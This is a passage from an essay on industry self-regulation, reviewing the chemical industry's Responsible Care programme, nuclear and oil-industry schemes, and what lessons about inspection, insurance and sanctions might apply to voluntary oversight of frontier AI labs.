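The chemical industry's Responsible Care program avoided the problem of who pays first because its members built nothing together and each paid for its own improvements. It began in Canada in 1985, a year after a gas leak at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. The main American trade association adopted it in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of the industry, according to *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004). Members promised to follow codes on issues such as preventing pollution. No company could hold up another's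 investment, but members could easily free ride, because a better reputation for the industry would also help those that had changed nothing.

*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) examined whether the programme worked and concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but that members were improving more slowly than non-members. Companies with worse problems may have been keener to join, so this doesn't prove that joining slowed their progress.

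Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to allow for this. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and used factors that affected whether a company joined but shouldn't otherwise have affected its pollution. They found no sign that membership reduced pollution, and in some of their calculations members' plants polluted more than comparable plants owned by non-members.

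A code without inspections can attract the wrong members. Suppose membership brings a company $5 million worth of goodwill, and following the code costs a careful company $2 million and a careless one $8 million. If nobody checks, the careless company joins, ignores the code and gains the full $5 million. If an inspector would catch it and the association would expel it at once, it gains nothing by joining. The careful company still joins and gains $3 million.

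The American association could expel members, but the National Commission cites research suggesting that informal pressure mattered more. At industry meetings, executives from leading companies pressed lagging companies to improve. The nuclear operators relied on similar pressure, but also had inspectors, grades and an insurer that read the grades. In 2005, when its programme was 16 years old, the American association made independent certification compulsory for every member, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

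### What carries over to AI labs?

The oil companies' full system arrived more than two years late, but it was still useful because deep wells in 2015 were much like those in 2010. A set of AI tests that arrived so late would probably be useless. Labs could still copy the interim system by pooling the tests and secure computers they already have while they build something better. The nuclear operators' discipline would be harder to copy because it was slow. At least three years passed between the first bad report on Peach Bottom and the dismissals. If the length of the tasks AI can complete kept doubling every four months, it would grow about 500-fold in three years.

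Labs also have more to hide from each other than nuclear operators did. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 sold power in separate territories and used a small number of reactor designs, so an inspector from another operator was unlikely to steal customers. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks inside Anthropic could learn things that are very valuable to OpenAI. The National Commission had a similar concern about oil, where companies use more varied technology and guard it more closely. Labs will probably need inspectors who don't work for a competitor, which makes inspection more expensive. The Institute had about 250 nuclear specialists and matched the industry's salaries to keep them. If a body for AI needed as many, and each cost $1 million a year, six labs splitting the cost equally would each pay about $42 million a year.

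The small number of frontier labs should help. Four oil companies were able to agree within days of capping the well, and 26 chief executives could meet in one room to hear each other's grades. There were too many chemical companies for that kind of scrutiny. But a small group also depends more on each member. SEMATECH survived losing three of its 14 companies, while SAFA would have only three founders and might not survive losing one.

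The biggest difference between these industries and AI is regulation. An oil company can't drill in federal waters without a permit, and a nuclear operator can't run a reactor without a licence. FINRA's members are in a similar position, but American AI labs need no general licence to release a model.

The suspension of oil drilling also hurt companies that had done nothing wrong, which gave them a reason to pay for a system to contain spills by other companies, such as BP. Governments have so far acted mainly against individual AI labs, as when one government's order led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026. A lab may even gain customers when a rival has an accident. Labs therefore have less reason to fear shared punishment, the fear that kept nuclear operators cooperating.

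Labs could create some of that shared interest by insuring each other. Suppose seven labs owned a mutual insurer, and one lab's model caused $700 million of damage. If they split the loss equally, each would pay $100 million, so all seven would want to know about such problems beforehand. But the careless lab would also pay only $100 million, so the insurer would have to inspect its members and charge the riskier ones more, as the nuclear insurer did. It would also struggle to price coverage for disasters that have never happened.

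Without a regulator or an insurer, a voluntary scheme for AI would look more like Responsible Care than the nuclear Institute. The White House accord has no penalties, though it does ask for outside auditors, which the chemical association didn't require of all its members until 2005. The National Commission warns against relying on goodwill alone, using an example from finance. In 2004 the SEC started a voluntary programme that left large investment banks to assess their own risks. Four years later, after banks had badly misjudged their exposure to falling house prices, the SEC's chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" and ended it.
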